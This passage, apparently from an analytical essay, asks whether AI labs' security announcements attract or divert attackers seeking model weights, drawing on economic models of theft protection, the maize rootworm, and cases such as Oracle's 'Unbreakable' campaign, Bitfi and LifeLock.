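Baumann and Friehe mainly asked whether people buy too much protection. The usual answer is yes, because part of the benefit comes from sending thieves to the neighbours. But when visible protection attracts thieves more than it deters them, people buy too little. Thieves then crowd around the protected houses, and one more protected house draws some of them away, which helps the other protected owners more than it hurts the unprotected ones. Baumann and Friehe conclude that governments might need to subsidise protection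 rather than tax it.

That result assumes a fixed number of thieves. In an extension where people choose between theft and lawful work, Baumann and Friehe find that the total effect on crime is ambiguous. When visible protection attracts thieves more than it deters them, less protection could even reduce crime by making theft less rewarding.

### Guarding a cheap prize badly to show that it is cheap

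The owners in that model can only choose whether to buy protection. An owner who can choose how much to show also has the option of looking poorer. Baumann, Denter and Friehe (2019) examine this option in *Hide or Show?*, using the contest described earlier, except that the prize has one of two values and only the owner knows which.

Suppose the prize is worth either 100 or 200 to its owner, and the thief values it at 80% of that. If the thief knew its value, the owner would show a protective effort of 31.25 when the prize is worth 100 and 62.5 when it is worth 200. In both cases the owner would keep the prize 62.5% of the time. After subtracting the effort, the owner would be left with an average of 31.25 in the first case and 62.5 in the second.

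But a thief who doesn't know the prize's value can't conclude from an effort of 31.25 that it is the less valuable one, because the owner of the more valuable prize could show 31.25 too. If the thief then mistook the more valuable prize for the less valuable one, he would put in 18.75, half of what he would put in for the more valuable prize, and the owner would net 93.75 instead of 62.5.

To be believed, the owner of the less valuable prize must show so little effort that an owner of the more valuable prize wouldn't want to copy it. If the thief thinks the prize is the less valuable one, an owner who shows effort d keeps it with probability √(d/80). An owner of the more valuable prize who copied that effort would net 200√(d/80) − d, and has no reason to copy it if this is no more than the 62.5 from being honest. Apart from absurdly high efforts, the highest effort that meets this condition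 is about 10.7.

The owner of the less valuable prize cuts visible protection from 31.25 to 10.7 only to show the thief that the prize isn't worth 200. The thief tries about as hard as before, so the owner keeps the prize 37% of the time rather than 62.5%, and the owner's average net gain falls to 25.9. The owner still does better this way, because they would net at most 15.6 if the thief believed the prize was the more valuable one.

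The richer owner would benefit if everybody hid their protection. If half of all owners have the more valuable prize, the formulas then give the richer owner an average net of 77, well above 62.5. But the poorer owner nets only 21.5, because the thief tries harder than he would if he knew the prize was the less valuable one. The poorer owner does better by showing an effort of 10.7, which the richer owner has no reason to copy. Once poorer owners do this, a thief can infer that anybody who still hides has the more valuable prize.

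These numbers illustrate the mechanism, and Baumann and colleagues have a more general result for two property values. An equilibrium in which owners show their protection always exists, but one in which both kinds of owner hide it exists only under restrictive circumstances. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing behaviour and the thief's beliefs match what owners do. The result requires a fairly sophisticated thief who, on seeing something unexpected, asks which kind of owner could have gained from it.

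I doubt a lab with an unremarkable model would advertise bad security, because its customers and regulators would see the advertisement too.

A lab can signal that a model is less worth stealing by publishing what the model cannot do. Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it said it had ruled out the need for safeguards stronger than ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. An attacker can check such a statement if the model is on sale, but otherwise has to take the lab's word for it.

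### Protection that points to the weak spot

Protection can also show attackers which part of a target is easiest to break into. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) models a defender who divides resources between sites before an attacker, such as a terrorist group, chooses where to strike. Only the defender knows how vulnerable one of the sites is. Adding guards at that site reduces the expected loss if it is attacked, but the attacker may infer from the guards that the site is vulnerable and become more likely to choose it.

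Powell finds that secrecy generally matters more than vulnerability if an extra dollar buys no more protection at a weak site than at a strong one. The defender then divides its resources the same way however weak the site is, so the attacker learns nothing from the division. If an extra dollar buys more protection at a weak site, fixing the site may matter more than keeping its weakness secret.

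Many weaknesses in computer systems probably belong to the easier kind, because closing an unnecessary account takes little effort and helps a lot. The timing of an announcement also matters. When Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it had cut the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, readers could infer that there had been too many, but that is of little use to an attacker once the accounts are gone. Announcing a plan to remove such accounts next year would help an attacker much more. OpenAI came closer to this in the same month when it acknowledged that a significant number of workloads had not yet moved to its safer set-up, although it had put those workloads on hold, which left less to attack.

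### The insect that follows the poison

Maize plants have a version of this problem. A seedling has embryonic roots, which grow from the embryo, and crown roots, which grow from the stem. Christelle Robert and colleagues reported in *A specialist root herbivore exploits defensive metabolites to locate nutritious tissues* that the crown roots are vital to the seedling's development, rich in nutrients, and better supplied with an insecticide called DIMBOA. The security writer Bruce Schneier applied the finding to his own field in *Security Systems as a Marker for High-Value Targets* (2011). As he describes it, most insects eat the embryonic roots, which are less nutritious but contain less poison, while the larva of the western corn rootworm, a beetle, goes straight for the crown roots. The larva lost interest in the crown roots of mutant plants that couldn't make the poisons.

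Machado, Theepan and colleagues (2021), in *The plant metabolome guides fitness-relevant foraging decisions of a specialist herbivore*, tested this more closely. They laid whole maize root systems on filter paper and released larvae onto them. After 30 minutes, five times as many larvae were on the crown roots as on the embryonic ones. The larvae also preferred crown roots when choosing between pieces of equal size, so root size and distance don't fully explain the preference. The preference vanished on a mutant with less than 3% of the normal level of the plant's main family of poisons, which includes DIMBOA. When the researchers added a compound of iron and DIMBOA to the mutant's crown roots, the larvae preferred them again.

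Machado and colleagues changed how well roots were protected while leaving their sugar content much the same, and the attackers chose the better-protected roots. Nobody has run a similar experiment with burglars, and few studies of human thieves come close.

The rootworm also shows that attraction depends on the attacker as well as the target. For most insects, the poison makes sₓ tiny, so the richer root isn't worth the risk. For the rootworm, sₓ is close to s₀, so even a modest difference in nutrition is enough. In the town with the alarms, thieves infer that protected houses are worth four times as much as unprotected ones, so an alarm attracts any thief whose chance of success it cuts by less than three quarters. An amateur whose chance falls from 50% to 2% would avoid houses with alarms. A professional whose chance falls from 50% to 40% would target only those houses.

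Schneier calls the rootworm "immune", which is a little too strong. The insect uses the poison DIMBOA to find its food, but enough DIMBOA still protects the plant. The review *Plant defense and herbivore counter-defense* describes an experiment in which DIMBOA applied to maize roots killed more of the larvae. It also reports that a maize line with 1,300 micrograms of DIMBOA per gram of root suffered less damage than a line with 400.

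Machado and colleagues found that the larva uses sugars, a direct sign of nutrition, as well as poison to guide it. Even when it could detect almost none of either, it kept a substantial part of its ability to feed and survive on maize. A plant that hid its poison would therefore still get eaten. Similarly, if a lab kept quiet about its security, attackers could still judge the value of its models from published benchmark scores.

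One of Schneier's readers objected that owners protect things according to what the things are worth to them, and a thief may not want them. The reader gave a home insurance policy as an example. Another reader replied that nobody bothers to guard something no one else wants. The first reader's objection has some force for AI labs, because a lab may tighten security to protect customers' data or satisfy an auditor. An attacker who wants model weights would learn much less about their value from that kind of upgrade.

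### Burglaries and data breaches

Burglary statistics seem at first to be evidence against the idea that visible protection attracts thieves. Baumann and Friehe cite American figures for 2010, when households with incomes between $15,000 and $25,000 suffered 32.8 burglaries per thousand, and those with incomes of $75,000 or more suffered 16.7. Richer households also spend more on protection.

But attraction is measured by attempts, and these figures don't show how many attempts failed. We can treat them as successful burglaries and assume for simplicity that all of the richer households have protection and none of the poorer ones do. If protection cuts a burglar's chance of success by 60%, as in the example above, the richer households must have faced about 1.27 times as many attempts as the poorer ones. If it cuts the chance by only 30%, they faced about 0.73 times as many. The same two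 figures could therefore mean that protection attracts burglars or that it diverts them, as Baumann and Friehe point out in general terms.

Canadian figures seem to give more support to the idea that visible protection attracts criminals. According to *Property crime and private protection allocation within cities*, rich households there invest more in protection than their neighbours and yet fall victim to property crime more often, although rich neighbourhoods as a whole are less exposed. The paper explains this without assuming that protection signals wealth. Criminals choose a neighbourhood, then spend effort comparing its homes, and so find the richer ones. An expensive car in the drive, for example, can show a burglar that a household is rich whether or not it has an alarm.

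Tseloni and colleagues compared individual security devices using the national crime survey for England and Wales. Locks and lights seemed to protect homes, particularly in combination, but homes with only a burglar alarm did no better than homes with no security, and if anything did worse. This fits the attraction condition, since an alarm doesn't physically stop anyone and so may suggest wealth without making the burglary much harder. But people also buy alarms because they live in areas with many burglaries or have already been burgled, so it's hard to tell from a survey whether the alarm or the burglary came first.

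The closest evidence about companies comes from Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018), who found that American firms that mentioned trade secrets in their annual reports were more likely to suffer a later data breach than firms that didn't. The reports are public and came before the breaches, so they could have attracted hackers. However, firms that mention trade secrets presumably have more of them, and hackers may have targeted these firms for reasons unrelated to the reports. The study also covers only announcements that something valuable exists. A security claim also signals that an attack is less likely to succeed, which mentioning trade secrets doesn't obviously do.

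All of this makes it plausible that visible protection can prompt theft attempts, especially where the protection is weak and the value is otherwise hard to see, but none of it shows that this has ever happened to a firm. A convincing test would have to randomly vary visible protection among targets that look equally valuable, and count both failed and successful attempts.

### What an upgrade reveals about a model

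Whether a security announcement attracts attackers depends on how much it raises their estimate of the prize. That estimate should hardly rise for a model already on sale, because anyone can pay to use the model, test it against its rivals and read the lab's own account of what it can do. The announcement then mainly changes attackers' expected chance of success, so it should deter them or send them elsewhere, as it does when thieves know what every house contains. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on the day it launched Claude Opus 4, so attackers could infer little about the model from the upgrade.

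Stronger security can reveal that an unreleased model is worth stealing, because outsiders don't know how good the model is. If the lab's policy ties stronger security to a capability threshold, an upgrade suggests that the model may have reached it. The more often labs upgrade for other reasons, the weaker that evidence is.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab's unreleased model has crossed a threshold. The weights are worth 100 to the attacker if it has and 20 if it hasn't, or 36 on average. The lab then announces stronger security. The attacker believes labs do this 90% of the time when a model has crossed the threshold, and 30% of the time when it hasn't, whether as a precaution or to please customers. By Bayes' rule, the attacker should now put the chance at 43%, which raises the expected value of the weights from 36 to about 54.

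The lab is now a more attractive target for any attacker whose chance of success fell by less than about a third. If labs upgraded only after a model had crossed the threshold, the expected value would jump to 100, and the chance of success would have to fall by 64% to offset that. If labs upgraded just as often whether or not a model had crossed the threshold, attackers would learn nothing about the model from an upgrade, and any drop in their chance of success would make the lab a less attractive target. These numbers are invented, but early and routine upgrades do seem to have a benefit beyond the protection itself. By preparing ASL-3 before its best model needed it, Anthropic also made the standard a less reliable sign of a dangerous model.

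The same announcement may deter one attacker and attract another. Suppose a lab announces an upgrade to ASL-3 for an unreleased model. A criminal gang learns that the weights may be more valuable, but also that it now has a much worse chance of stealing them. An intelligence agency learns the same thing about the weights, but also that the lab doesn't promise to stop attackers like it. Like the rootworm, the agency learns about the prize from a defence that may not stop it, unless it already knows about the model from its own sources.

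Labs often describe a model's capabilities themselves. OpenAI did so for Astra in a post on August 7, 2026, almost four weeks before the release began. If the post made Astra a more attractive target, its statement about the model's hacking ability is a likelier reason than its passage on security. Once the hacking ability was public, the security passage could add little to an attacker's estimate of Astra's value, and leaving it out would probably not have made the model safer.

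If a lab announces a security upgrade without explaining it, attackers who know its policy can work out that a model may have reached a threshold, and they may guess that the model is more dangerous than it is. This could matter most for models that automate AI research, which a lab might use internally for months before selling them. During that time outsiders can't test the model, and a sudden improvement in the lab's security may be one of the few public signs that it exists.

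## Have boasts about security brought attacks?

Hiding a model's value may not help a lab much if boasting about security itself draws attackers. The best-known example of such a boast is probably Oracle's 2001 "Unbreakable" campaign, during which the company reported a tenfold rise in attacks on its website.

### Oracle's count of its own attackers

Oracle's advertisements for its 9i software ended with the words "Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in." The slogan was partly about reliability, because the software could keep a website running after one server failed, but chief executive Larry Ellison was also talking about hackers. *Oracle Chief Challenges Hackers* (Niccolai, 2001) reports that he told an audience at the Comdex trade show in Las Vegas on November 12, "You can't break in." Ellison said colleagues had asked whether he was crazy, since every hacker in the world would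 now attack Oracle's sites. He said attacks had risen tenfold since the campaign began, to 1,000 a day.

Oracle gave bigger numbers at its OpenWorld conference in December, The Irish Times reported in *Oracle's 'unbreakable' boast attracting hackers*. Mark Jarvis, the chief marketing officer, said the site normally received about 3,000 attacks a week but was receiving 30,000 seven weeks into the campaign. Mary Ann Davidson, the chief security officer, gave a third version in 2003, when she said port scans had jumped from 2,000 a week to 30,000, according to iTnews' *Oracle unshakeable on unbreakable promise*. A port scan only checks which services a computer offers to outsiders and does not break into it.

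| Who gave the figures | Usual number per week | Number per week during the campaign | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellison, November 2001 | About 700 (implied) | About 7,000 | Attacks |
| Jarvis, December 2001 | About 3,000 | 30,000 | Attacks |
| Davidson, 2003 | 2,000 | 30,000 | Port scans |

The three executives' figures for what was normal before the campaign differ by a factor of more than four. Two of them were promoting the software when they spoke, and Jarvis called the campaign the company's most successful marketing effort ever. Some rise probably happened, since Davidson was still describing it two years later, but its size is unknown.

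It is also unclear how many of the attackers had heard of the slogan. Jarvis said most of them tried flaws in Windows NT, although Oracle ran its site on Unix, and he took this as a sign of how hopeless they were. It could equally mean that they weren't aiming at Oracle. Automated tools try the same Windows flaws on every address they find, and two worms that attacked Microsoft's web servers, Code Red and Nimda, spread across the internet in the second half of 2001. Anyone seriously taking up Ellison's challenge would presumably have checked what the site ran on. Another large company's logs from the same seven weeks would help to separate the slogan's effect from the background level of attacks, but Oracle offered no such comparison.

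Oracle said in January 2002 that none of the attacks had succeeded (Salkever, 2002, *Backing Up Oracle's "Unbreakable" Vow*). If that is true, the website suffered more attempts without more losses, one of the outcomes that the models of visible protection allow.

### The man who broke the unbreakable software

Security researchers did more harm to the slogan than the crowd at the website did. In December 2001, David Litchfield of the British firm NGSSoftware disclosed a buffer overflow in Oracle's application server. In a buffer overflow, software accepts more input than it has room for, which can let an outsider run commands on the machine. The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* reported that Litchfield had found at least seven more flaws that autumn, some of them serious enough to let attackers in.

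Accounts differ on whether the slogan prompted him. According to The Register, he found the flaws while developing a product that scans Oracle software for weaknesses. But when the Dutch magazine Optimize asked whether the word "Unbreakable" was the direct reason, he said that in effect it was, and recalled downloading the software after he heard the claim and finding most of the problems that same day (*Hackers nemen Ellison's handschoen op*, 2002). Both accounts could be true if he was already working on a scanner and the slogan made him look harder.

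The boast may therefore have sped up the discovery, but people were already looking for flaws. Computerworld New Zealand's *Oracle unbreakable?* reports that another research team had found serious flaws in earlier versions of the database before Ellison's speech. One of Litchfield's worst flaws had been in the database since at least 1999, so an attacker could have found it even without the boast.

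Litchfield told Oracle about the flaws and waited for fixes before he published the details in February 2002. By then, patches or workarounds existed for all of the flaws, according to eWeek's *Oracle9i Security Flaws Revealed*, and Litchfield had told The Register that he knew of no hackers exploiting them. The author's note in Litchfield (2007), *The Oracle® Hacker's Handbook*, attributes his reputation as the leading expert on Oracle security to finding a flaw that disproved the campaign.

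The 30,000 weekly attacks and Litchfield's discoveries had very different results, though accounts of the case tend to treat them as the same punishment for the same boast. People who probe a website for bragging rights and fail do its owner little harm. A researcher who reports a flaw and waits for the repair embarrasses the company but leaves its customers safer. A lab that boasts about the security of its weights should fear only theft or damage.

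A researcher's motive is a poor guide to which of these will follow. According to eWeek's summary, Davidson later complained that researchers who publish flaws before a patch is available endanger the industry with their "thirst for fame". Litchfield presumably liked fame too, but he waited for a patch before publishing.

Davidson told Salkever that calling software unbreakable was like having "a big bull's-eye" on it, and that her part of the company had resisted the idea. But she also thought the campaign made Oracle's programmers more careful, because no team wanted to be the one that embarrassed the company. Each had to complete a questionnaire on the 15 most common security mistakes. If she was right, the boast made the software somewhat more secure, which could have partly offset the extra attention from attackers.

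### A wallet and a government app

In July 2018, Bitfi, which sold a device for storing cryptocurrency, made an even bolder boast than Oracle's. Its promoter John McAfee, known for McAfee antivirus software, called the device the "world's first unhackable device", and Bitfi offered $100,000 to anyone who could hack it, as Reisinger (2018) reported in *John McAfee Will Give You $100K If You Crack His ‘Unhackable’ Crypto-Wallet*. The terms of the offer, which a researcher reproduced on rya.nc, described the company's security as "absolute" and attempts to break it as "futile".

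Researchers responded within days. Munro's *Hacking the Bitfi. Part 1* (2018) said on July 31 that many of them had taken exception to the claim, and that his firm had bought some wallets to test it. The Next Web's *John McAfee’s ‘unhackable’ Bitcoin wallet (allegedly) got hacked* (2018) reported that, by August 2, another researcher had claimed to have full control of the device's software. This is much better evidence that a boast provoked attacks than Oracle's traffic figures, because the people involved named the boast as their reason.

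They did not get the reward, which required taking coins from a wallet locked with an unknown passcode. McAfee replied on Twitter that "No-one got any coins." After a 15-year-old researcher posted a video of a further attack, the company dropped the word "unhackable", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bitfi Retracts 'Unhackable' Claims*.

None of these accounts reports that a thief used the flaws to steal from a customer, but it is unclear how much the research improved the wallets. Cybergibbons' *Bitfi*, a researcher's post from almost 11 months later, says the company still hadn't told its users about two serious weaknesses. One let someone holding the device recover the keys to the owner's money within minutes. Publishing a flaw protects customers only if the company fixes it or at least warns them.

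A more recent boast came from the European Commission. On April 15, 2026, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that an app for proving one's age online was ready and wrote that it had the "Highest privacy standards in the world". The next day a British security consultant, Paul Moore, published a recording of himself bypassing the app's protections in under two minutes. SOFX's *EU Declared Age App “Ready” While GitHub Flagged it Unfit* (2026) noted that the app's public code page already carried a warning that the code wasn't suitable for real-world use.

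Moore gained publicity, and the Commission lost some credibility. The public could not yet use the app, so there were few users to harm. A patch appeared the next day, according to *The EU's Age Verification App Was Hacked in Two Minutes* (Zukas, 2026), a post on a VPN company's blog. Two weeks later, the Commission was still urging countries to introduce the app quickly.

It is hard to say how much of this the boast caused. An official app for checking people's ages across Europe was bound to interest researchers, and its open code made it easy to inspect. The boast probably did more to make Moore's recording newsworthy than to prompt him to examine the app.

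### Provocation is a separate effect

Bitfi's boast gave researchers a new reason to attack its wallets, the credit they would get for proving the boast false. Target painting does not explain their interest, because they had learned nothing new about what the wallets contained. In terms of the deterrence models, provocation raises the value of a successful attack regardless of what the protected property is worth.

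Disproving a boast about security is also easier than stealing what the system protects. To disprove the claim that the Bitfi wallet was "unhackable", a critic only had to show that the device could be hacked, without getting the coins out. If a lab announced that nobody could break into its systems, someone could embarrass it by breaking into a minor website that held no model weights.

How much recognition an attacker gains by disproving a security boast depends on the wording. Disproving "unhackable" makes a headline, but disproving Anthropic's narrower claim about "sophisticated non-state attackers" would take a demonstration by an attacker of that kind. Attackers also gain less recognition once someone else has disproved the boast. An intelligence agency may gain nothing from disproving it, because it usually wants the theft to stay secret and so can't take the credit.

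A company can provoke attackers without saying anything about its own security. HBGary Federal, a small American security firm, did so in February 2011, when its chief executive, Aaron Barr, told the *Financial Times* that he had identified the leaders of Anonymous, a loose group of activist hackers. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that members of the group broke into the firm's systems that same weekend and posted executives' e-mails online.

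Anonymous said it acted after learning that the company planned to sell the FBI a document about dozens of the group's members, according to ITPro's *Anonymous hackers hit FBI collaborator*. The hackers accessed around 50,000 emails, defaced the company's website and took over another site belonging to Greg Hoglund, a founder of its sister company, HBGary. Hoglund expected the leak to cost HBGary millions of dollars. Barr resigned, according to ITPro's *HBGary CEO steps down after Anonymous breach*.

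Barr had threatened to expose particular people, which gave them an obvious reason to retaliate and to discredit his findings. The firm's poor defences then made the attack easy. The attackers got in through a support server and an insecure website, and Barr's own password gave them control of the e-mail system. The case is good evidence that threatening hackers is dangerous. It provides very little evidence about security claims, although people often tell it as a story about a security firm punished for arrogance, which makes it sound like Oracle's.

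### The chief executive who published his number

Thieves did respond to a boast by LifeLock, an American company that sold protection against identity theft. From 2006, its advertisements showed the Social Security number of its chief executive, Todd Davis. In one that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2010) later used as an exhibit, Davis said, "[T]his really is my social security number." Americans use these numbers to apply for loans and open accounts, so a thief who knows one can try to borrow in its owner's name.

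By May 2008, Davis knew of at least 87 attempts to steal his identity, according to CBS News' *ID Protection Spokesman Has ID Stolen*. He said only one had succeeded, when a man in Texas got a $500 loan in 2007. Schneier argued in *LifeLock and Identity Theft* that even this wasn't really identity theft, because LifeLock cleared it up and Davis's credit report stayed clean.

Davis's count was already wrong. Someone in Georgia had opened a phone account in his name in October 2007, and he didn't find out until November 2008, after the phone company had authorised a collection agency to recover $2,390. Phoenix New Times' *Cracking LifeLock*, published in May 2010, found at least 13 successful thefts. Davis disputed that all of them were true identity thefts and replied that LifeLock had stopped "hundreds" of other attempts, according to IAPP (2010), an association of privacy professionals.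 LifeLock could count blocked attempts much sooner than successful ones, and an AI lab would have the same difficulty with a quiet theft of its weights.

The thieves got phone service, gifts and small loans. The unpaid debts the newspaper listed total about $4,000 to $5,400, depending on whether some of the collection agencies were chasing the same bills. Lenders and phone companies, which had not made the boast, bore most of the loss. LifeLock had signed up a million customers by May 2008. In 2010 it paid $12 million to settle charges of deceptive advertising, which concerned its promises to customers, not the thefts from Davis.

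The LifeLock campaign is a poor test of whether boasting attracts thieves, because the company also published a Social Security number that made the crime possible. Some of the thieves may have just needed a number to put on a form. Similarly, if a lab challenged hackers and published an employee's password, a break-in would reveal little about whether the challenge had attracted them. LifeLock's co-founder and its spokesman had also given their numbers to reporters, but stopped early on. Their experience might have been a useful comparison, but the newspaper did not report what happened to them.

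### Firms that held something useful

Spies have attacked security firms for reasons that have little to do with boasting. Breaking into RSA, for example, was a way of getting at its customers. RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that generated login codes for employees of other organisations. In March 2011, it disclosed that intruders had stolen information about the tokens, and in June it confirmed that someone had used this information in an attack on Lockheed Martin, a large American defence contractor.

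FireEye, which investigated break-ins for companies and governments, announced in December 2020 that a state-backed attacker had stolen the tools it used to test clients' defences. The attacker had also looked for information about some of its government customers. It got in through a tampered update to network software made by SolarWinds. Some 18,000 organisations had installed the update, but the attacker followed up in only a small fraction of them, choosing FireEye from thousands of networks it could already enter.

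Both companies sold security and had presumably praised their own products. But the access each could provide is enough to explain the attacks, since a spy who wants to enter a defence contractor's network has reason to attack a company that can provide a way in, whether or not it has boasted.

A 2026 incident at Anthropic looks more like these cases than like Bitfi's, though the people involved were apparently not spies. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a small group from a private online forum got into the Mythos model on the day Anthropic announced that only a few firms could test it. Anthropic described the model as capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks. The company said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. The group reportedly used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity,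 and neither Bloomberg nor Anthropic said its weights were stolen.

Anthropic's announcement had made the model sound powerful and hard to get, which would attract curious people even if the company had said nothing about its security. Being told they weren't allowed in may also have provoked them, and there isn't enough in the reports to tell the two motives apart.

### The boasts that nobody remembers

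All of these boasts became famous because something happened afterwards. Suppose that 200 companies boast about their security in a given year, and that 5% of all companies suffer an attack that makes the news, whether they boast or not. Ten of the boasters will then be attacked by pure coincidence. Journalists will enjoy those ten stories far more than the attacks on companies that had kept quiet, and nobody will write about the other 190. (The numbers are invented, but the problem is real.)

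Some loud security claims were not followed by an obvious surge in attacks. In 2006, Apple ran a television advertisement in which a PC character had caught a virus and a Mac character was not worried. Criminals did not target Macs in large numbers for years afterwards, probably because far more people owned PCs. No single piece of malware infected more than half a million Macs until Flashback in 2012. Oracle itself sold "Unbreakable Linux" from 2006, apparently without a tenfold rise in attacks, though the name was mostly about reliability and support.

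Neither these two examples nor the failures are a random sample. A fair test would start with a list of security claims compiled before anybody looked at what happened next, and would match each company with a similar one that had made no claim. It would count attacks on both in the same way before and after the claim, with separate counts for port scans, published flaws and actual losses. It would also have to allow for product launches, since companies often boast about security when they release something new, and new products attract researchers anyway.

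Researchers attack AI companies that haven't provoked them. In July 2026, three researchers in India used Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of some users of OpenAI's community forum. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* mentions no boast by OpenAI about its security. The researchers wanted to point out weaknesses to OpenAI, which pays for such reports, and hoped to gain access to one of its less restricted hacking models.

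There is much less evidence that boasts attract thieves. LifeLock's is the only security boast among these cases that clearly preceded a series of thefts, and the company had also given thieves the means to commit them. No surge of attacks is publicly known to have followed Anthropic's ASL-3 announcement in 2025, but this is weak evidence that the announcement was harmless, since AI labs don't publish regular counts of attempted break-ins and a skilled thief would try to avoid detection.

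## Where do attackers go when one lab looks harder to rob than its rivals?

If a lab announces better security and sees no surge of attacks, the announcement may have diverted attackers to another lab. That benefits the first lab, but attackers may steal more overall than if it had improved its security without announcing it.

Suppose an attacker has the staff for one attack at a time, and each attack costs him 5. Lab A's model is worth 100 to him, and he has a 30% chance of stealing it. Lab B's is worth 80, with a 25% chance, and lab C's is worth 50, with a 30% chance. His expected profit is 25 at A, 15 at B and 10 at C, so he attacks A. The expected value of what he steals is 30, which is 30% of 100.

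Lab A then hardens its systems and cuts the attacker's chance of success there to 10%. The table shows what happens if A announces this, if A hides it, and if the announcement also reveals that A's model is really worth 300.

| What lab A does | He expects to net at A | At B | At C | He attacks | Average theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 15 | 10 | A | 30 |
| Hardens and announces it | 5 | 15 | 10 | B | 20 |
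| Hardens secretly | 25 (really 5) | 15 | 10 | A | 10 |
| Hardens, and the announcement reveals a value of 300 | 25 | 15 | 10 | A | 30 |

Lab A prefers to announce its strong security, because its average loss then drops to zero. Everyone else should prefer that A keep quiet, because the attacker then wastes effort on the lab where he is most likely to fail.

If A's model is worth 300, keeping quiet doesn't help. An attacker who thought it was worth 100 would try A anyway, and would have a 10% chance of stealing something worth three times what he expected. A would do better to show its protection without revealing the model's value, which is difficult if its policy ties stronger security to more dangerous models. If the model were worth only 100 but attackers believed it was worth 300, they would go to A and steal only 10 on average.

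The harm from announcing depends on whether B is worth attacking. If an attack cost 21 instead of 5, A would be the only profitable target before the upgrade. Announcing the upgrade would then end all theft, while hiding it would leave average theft at 10.

An attacker may also discover hidden protection by failing. Suppose he starts out 90% sure that each attempt on A still has a 30% chance of success, and gives a 10% probability that the chance has fallen to 10%. He will switch to B once his estimate for A drops below 20%, which takes nine failures in a row. But if the true chance is 10% per attempt, he has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. Secrecy could therefore keep him from detecting the protection for many attempts, but A would remain his target during that time.

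### Why owners like protection that thieves can see

Shavell's *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (1991) works out how this conflict affects what owners spend. In its model, a household that spends x on protection faces a chance p that a thief will enter and loses s(x) if one does. The household chooses x to minimise p × s(x) + x, its expected loss plus its spending.

If thieves can't see the protection, one household's spending has no effect on p. The household keeps spending until the last dollar saves exactly a dollar of stolen goods, which in symbols is

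−p × s′(x) = 1

where s′(x) is the change in the amount stolen for each extra dollar of protection. If thieves can see the protection, p falls too, and the condition becomes

−p′(x) × s(x) − p × s′(x) = 1

In the model, households also benefit from sending the thief to somebody else's house, so they spend more on visible protection, such as iron bars, than on hidden protection, such as a safe.

If every household installs bars, thieves have no easier house to go to, and burglary falls only if some thieves give up. In Shavell's illustration, a household that installs bars alone may feel almost certain that a thief will go elsewhere, but bars on every house might only halve the risk. Sending thieves to other houses protects one household without reducing burglary overall, which is the usual reason to expect households to buy too much visible protection. They may also buy too little, because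 a household acting alone ignores its small contribution to discouraging thieves in general.

Shavell also noted that an owner can make hidden protection visible, for example with a window sticker saying that a car has an alarm. A security claim does the same for a lab, and being able to make one gives the lab a reason to pay for the protection. In the example, hardening saves lab A 30 on average if it can announce it, but only 20 if it can't. If hardening costs 25, a lab that can't announce won't harden, and the average theft stays at 30. If A can announce, it hardens, and the average theft falls to 20, even though the attacker moves to B.

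Shavell's assumption that theft is only a transfer fits model weights badly. If the thief's gain cancels the owner's loss, society loses only what people spend on protection and on stealing. That is defensible for a television, but less so for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because each theft could also harm other people.

In Hotte and Van Ypersele's model (*Individual protection against property crime*, 2008), visible protection always harms other potential victims. Hidden protection discourages thieves in general, because they can't tell who has it. Visible protection reduces how much effort criminals direct at its owner, but not what each unit of that effort earns them, presumably because thieves keep moving between targets until effort earns the same everywhere. So even if a lab's visible security diverts most attackers, those who still target it aren't necessarily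 making a mistake.

If visible protection sends attackers elsewhere, the best-protected labs have the most to gain from publicizing it. In *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (2009), Cremonini and Nizovtsev found that well-protected targets can signal their superior protection to deter attackers who want money. In an earlier paper, *Understanding and influencing attackers’ decisions* (2006), they found that well-protected systems have stronger incentives to reveal their security than poorly protected ones. In their analysis, a security measure also has a larger effect when attackers can compare targets and switch between them.

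Their reasoning is that attackers prefer less-protected targets when the targets are otherwise equal. AI labs seldom are, because the lab with the best protection may also have the most valuable model. An announcement with a lot of detail about the model can then attract more attackers than it diverts, as in the last row of the table. Announcements by well-protected labs can also hurt a lab that has equally good security but doesn't announce it, since attackers may take its silence for weak security.

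Lab B may respond by spending more on security to push its new attacker elsewhere. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) considers attackers who choose the defender with the highest value multiplied by the chance of a breach. Each defender then spends to avoid being that target, and much of the spending only moves the attack to someone else. Bono argues that defenders will spend too much on their own protection and too little on sharing information about attacks, which would help all of them. This is an economic argument that Bono has not formally derived for a group of competing defenders.

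The race does have some benefit, because each lab's effort to drive the attacker away also reduces how much he steals on average. If B responds to A's announcement by publicly cutting his chance of success from 25% to 18%, he moves to C, and the average theft drops from 20 to 15. If C then cuts his chance from 30% to 28%, he returns to B, and the average drops to 14.4. Whether this is worth the money depends on what the hardening costs and how much harm a stolen model would do.

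Poorer labs may be unable to keep up as richer labs add security. *Property crime and private protection allocation within cities* describes a similar race, in which households in rich neighbourhoods compete to protect themselves and drive criminals toward poorer neighbourhoods. A small lab with a nearly competitive model and few security engineers would be in much the same position as a poor neighbourhood.

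### The tracker that thieves couldn't see

The best real-world test of hidden versus visible protection comes from cars. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car that helps police find the car if it is stolen. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had Lojack, so thieves were no less likely to target a car that had it, but they were more likely to get caught.

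NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of research by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack and roughly 60% of stolen cars overall. After the device arrived, car theft fell 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year. Buyers got less than a tenth of the benefit, and other car owners nearby got the rest.

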